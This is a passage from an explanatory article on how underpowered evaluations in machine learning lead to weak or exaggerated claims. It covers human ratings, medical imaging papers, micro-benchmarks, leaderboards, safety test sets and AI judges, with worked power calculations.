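Comparisons based on human ratings were smaller still. Card and colleagues collected 117 of them from 41 papers at EMNLP 2019, a conference on language processing. People rated 100 items or fewer in 69% of the comparisons and more than 200 in only 18%. In Card and colleagues' simulations, the most common design, with three raters and 100 items, could reliably detect only large gaps. The papers didn't report the number of ratings per item for 34% of the experiments, so readers can't calculate the power of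 those.

### Gains about as large as the noise

Bouthillier and colleagues compared the standard deviation σ of their own benchmark results with the improvements between successive record results on the website Papers with Code. Those improvements averaged about 2σ. With one run of each method, the standard error of the difference is 1.41σ, so a true gain of 2σ would be statistically significant only about 29% of the time. By the same calculation, reaching 80% takes four runs per method, or six with a t-test, which has to estimate σ from the runs.

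This calculation treats the two results as independent. Published models are usually tested on the same test set, which cancels part of the error, so a comparison of two finished models has more power than 29%. The noise from seeds and tuning does not cancel, and it still affects any claim about the methods themselves.

### Medical imaging

Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined 347 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a medical imaging conference. The papers covered classification, such as deciding whether a scan shows a disease, and segmentation, or outlining an organ or tumour. More than 80% showed the best score in bold, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers included a significance test. The median gain was 0.01, both in accuracy and in an overlap score for outlines that runs from 0 to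 1. The median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation.

For the papers that reported enough detail, Christodoulou and colleagues calculated the probability that the method ranked second was at least as good as the one ranked first. This probability exceeded 5% in 86% of 43 classification papers and 53% of 131 segmentation papers. It exceeded 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers. The calculation starts by assuming that either method is equally likely to be better, and its result behaves much like a one-sided p-value. A value above 5% therefore means that the evidence is weak, not that the top-ranked method is no better.

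The 86% is probably too high. Christodoulou and colleagues did not have the models' answers, so they assumed that both models classify the same 67% of the images correctly, the median from their own experiments. If the two accuracies average more than about 84%, the models must share more correct answers than that. The procedure then uses the lowest possible overlap, at which the two models never fail on the same image. Real models often fail on the same hard images, so their overlap is usually higher.

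For accuracies of 90% and 89% on 500 images, the substituted value implies that the models disagree on 21% of the images, which makes the probability of a false claim 31%. If they disagreed on 5%, the probability would be 16%, and it falls below 5% only if they disagree on fewer than about 2%. So a typical claim of a 1-point gain on 500 images is weakly supported under almost any realistic assumption, even if the count of such papers is inflated.

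Christodoulou and colleagues conclude that supporting a claimed gain of 0.01 takes a test set of at least 4,000 images for classification, eight times the median, and 620 for segmentation, ten times the median. An observed gain of 0.01 is convincing at these sizes, but they don't give 80% power to detect a true gain of 0.01, because about half of such studies would observe a smaller gain.

### Small subsets of large benchmarks

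Some researchers save money by testing a model on a small, carefully chosen part of a benchmark. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) used recorded answers from hundreds of models to test four ways of choosing the subset, along with random sampling. They looked for the smallest accuracy gap between two models at which the subset ranked them in the same order as the full benchmark at least 80% of the time.

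With ten questions, no method could reliably order models less than 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro or 6.5 points apart on GPQA. From about 250 questions, random sampling did about as well as the special methods for choosing questions. Among 32 models with 8 billion parameters, 51% of the pairs were at most 5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, too close to order reliably with a subset of 25 questions. Even with 1,000 questions, 21% of the pairs were too close to order reliably.

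Ranking two models correctly also takes far fewer questions than finding a significant difference between them. With a random subset, the gap must be about 0.84 standard errors to rank them correctly 80% of the time, but 2.80 standard errors to reach significance 80% of the time. A researcher who wants significance therefore needs about 11 times as many questions as these results suggest.

### Leaderboards and a stricter threshold

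Kotawala had the models' answers to individual questions, so he could measure the disagreement between models directly. He made 40 pairwise comparisons among five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using four benchmarks from a public leaderboard. He calls a gap resolved if the benchmark has enough items for 80% power to detect a gap of that size. Eleven of the 40 comparisons were unresolved: all seven with gaps of up to 2 points and four of the ten with gaps of 2 to 5 points. All 23 comparisons with larger gaps were resolved.

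A resolved gap is at least 2.80 standard errors from zero, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005 or less, whereas significance at the 5% level in the usual test requires only 1.96. An unresolved gap can therefore still be significant, and Kotawala stresses that "unresolved" doesn't mean the two models are equal. Even a well-planned study with exactly 80% power to detect the true gap will leave the gap unresolved half the time.

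On MMLU-Pro, four of the nine pairs of neighbours in the top ten were unresolved. The number rose to six when Kotawala allowed for the correlation between questions on the same subject. Converting his required sample sizes back into test statistics shows how far each of the six was from the two thresholds:

| Ranks compared | Gap (points) | z, treating questions as independent | z, grouping questions by subject |
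|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 0.10 | 1.66 | 1.52 |
| 4 and 5 | 6.61 | 14.8 | 2.63 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 4.04 | 1.56 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.08 | below 0.4 | below 0.1 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.86 | 2.68 | 1.96 |
| 9 and 10 | 0.22 | below 0.6 | below 0.4 |

Three of the four unresolved gaps are not significant by the ordinary standard even without grouping, but the gap between ranks 8 and 9 is (p = 0.007). Grouping matters most for the gap between ranks 5 and 6, which is highly significant if the questions are independent (p = 0.00006) but comes mainly from a few subjects and is not significant after the correction. The correction treats the 14 subjects as a sample from a larger set of possible subjects. Someone who only wants to compare the models on these 14 doesn't need it.

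### Safety tests and AI judges

According to Kaur, safety reports most often claim a 50% cut in harmful answers. If the old model fails on 1% of requests, the eight sets of test prompts in her audit have between 15% and 59% power to detect such a cut. Her figures match a one-sided test on two separate samples. That test would need about 3,700 prompts per model to reach 80% power, and the largest of the eight sets has 2,100.

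In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) recovered 60 gains on AI-judged benchmarks from papers published since 2024. These were gains in average score that could be converted to a scale from 0 to 5, and their median was 0.28 points. In Anand's own experiments, with 42 or more systems and nine judges, the smallest significant difference ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points, depending on the benchmark and the number of questions. The closest match is MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation tasks, where all 17 recovered gains were below the threshold of 0.54.

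The 0.54 threshold is only 1.96 standard errors, and the difference detectable with 80% power would be about 0.77. Two other choices make the threshold too high for some of the claims. The nine judges include a deliberately weak one and an outdated one, and their disagreements add noise. The calculation also tests whether judges in general would prefer the new system. A paper that claims only a higher score from one named judge has a lower threshold to meet, though that claim is less interesting.

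Anand also recovered 53 gains in win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers a system's answer. The median gain was 7.0 points, and 70% of the gains were below a threshold of roughly 10 points for one judge on a full-sized benchmark. A system also won 8.6 points more often when the judge saw its answer first than when it saw the same answer second. Only about 16% of the papers he audited controlled for order, so in the others order bias alone could have produced a typical gain.

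### Missed gains and exaggerated ones

An underpowered test misses most real improvements. It also distorts the ones it finds, as in the simulated comparison of two dialogue systems. In 2014 the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin described two distortions. A magnitude error (type M) is the average factor by which significant results exaggerate the true effect. A sign error (type S) is the chance that a significant result has the wrong sign.

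Suppose that a new model is truly 1 point better than the old one and that the two disagree on 10% of the items. The normal approximation gives:

| Test items | Power | Average size of a significant gap | Significant gaps that favour the worse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7% | 5.3 points | 11% |
| 500 | 11% | 3.4 points | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 17% | 2.5 points | 0.9% |
| 2,000 | 29% | 1.8 points | 0.1% |
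| 7,842 | 80% | 1.1 points | close to 0% |

With 1,000 items, a gap must be at least 2.0 points to be significant, so if the true gap is 1 point, every significant result is at least double the true value. Sign errors almost disappear as power grows. *Refiltering hypothesis tests to control sign error* (2016) gives 30% power as the level above which they become very unlikely, but significant results still exaggerate the true gap at higher power.

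Medical research has the same problem. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates that the clinical trials it covers have a median power of 13%. At that power, a significant result exaggerates the effect about 2.9 times. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes an example by Gelman and Carlin with 6% power, in which significant results exaggerated the effect 9.7-fold and 24% of them had the wrong sign.

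The exaggerated result then makes the next study too small. A team that plans its own test around a significant published gain of 2.5 points will use about 1,250 items. If the true gain is 1 point, that test has only 20% power. It will probably not find a significant gain, and readers may conclude that the first result was a fluke, although the improvement is real.

Many machine learning papers run no significance test and print the higher score in bold. This exaggerates gains less than publishing only significant results would, because small gains get published too. In the example with 1,000 items, the published gains would average about 1.3 points. But the practice leads to more wrong claims, since a model that is truly 1 point worse would still score higher 16% of the time.

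### Several benchmarks together

Researchers who accept these calculations can reply that a paper rarely relies on one benchmark. Card and colleagues raise the possibility that a model's results on several tasks may together support a claim, but leave it for future work. Combining benchmarks can raise power. If a new model is 1 point better than the baseline on each of ten benchmarks with 1,000 items each, and the two models disagree on 10% of the items, a test on one benchmark has 17% power, while a test of the average gain over all ten has 89%. A test that only counts wins has less power because it ignores the size of each gain. To reach significance at the 5% level, the new model must win on at least nine of the ten benchmarks, which happens only about half the time.

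Combining only two or three small benchmarks raises power much less. If the average claimed gains on MRPC and SST-2 are real, a test of the average gain across both has about 41% power, compared with 19% for MRPC alone and 35% for SST-2 alone.

The combined test supports a claim about the average over these benchmarks, not about any one of them. It works only if researchers choose the benchmarks before they see the results. If they compare two equally good models on 20 such benchmarks and report only the ten most favorable to the new model, it will usually appear to win on all or nearly all of them. More benchmarks do not replace more training runs, since a model from one lucky seed may do better on all ten.
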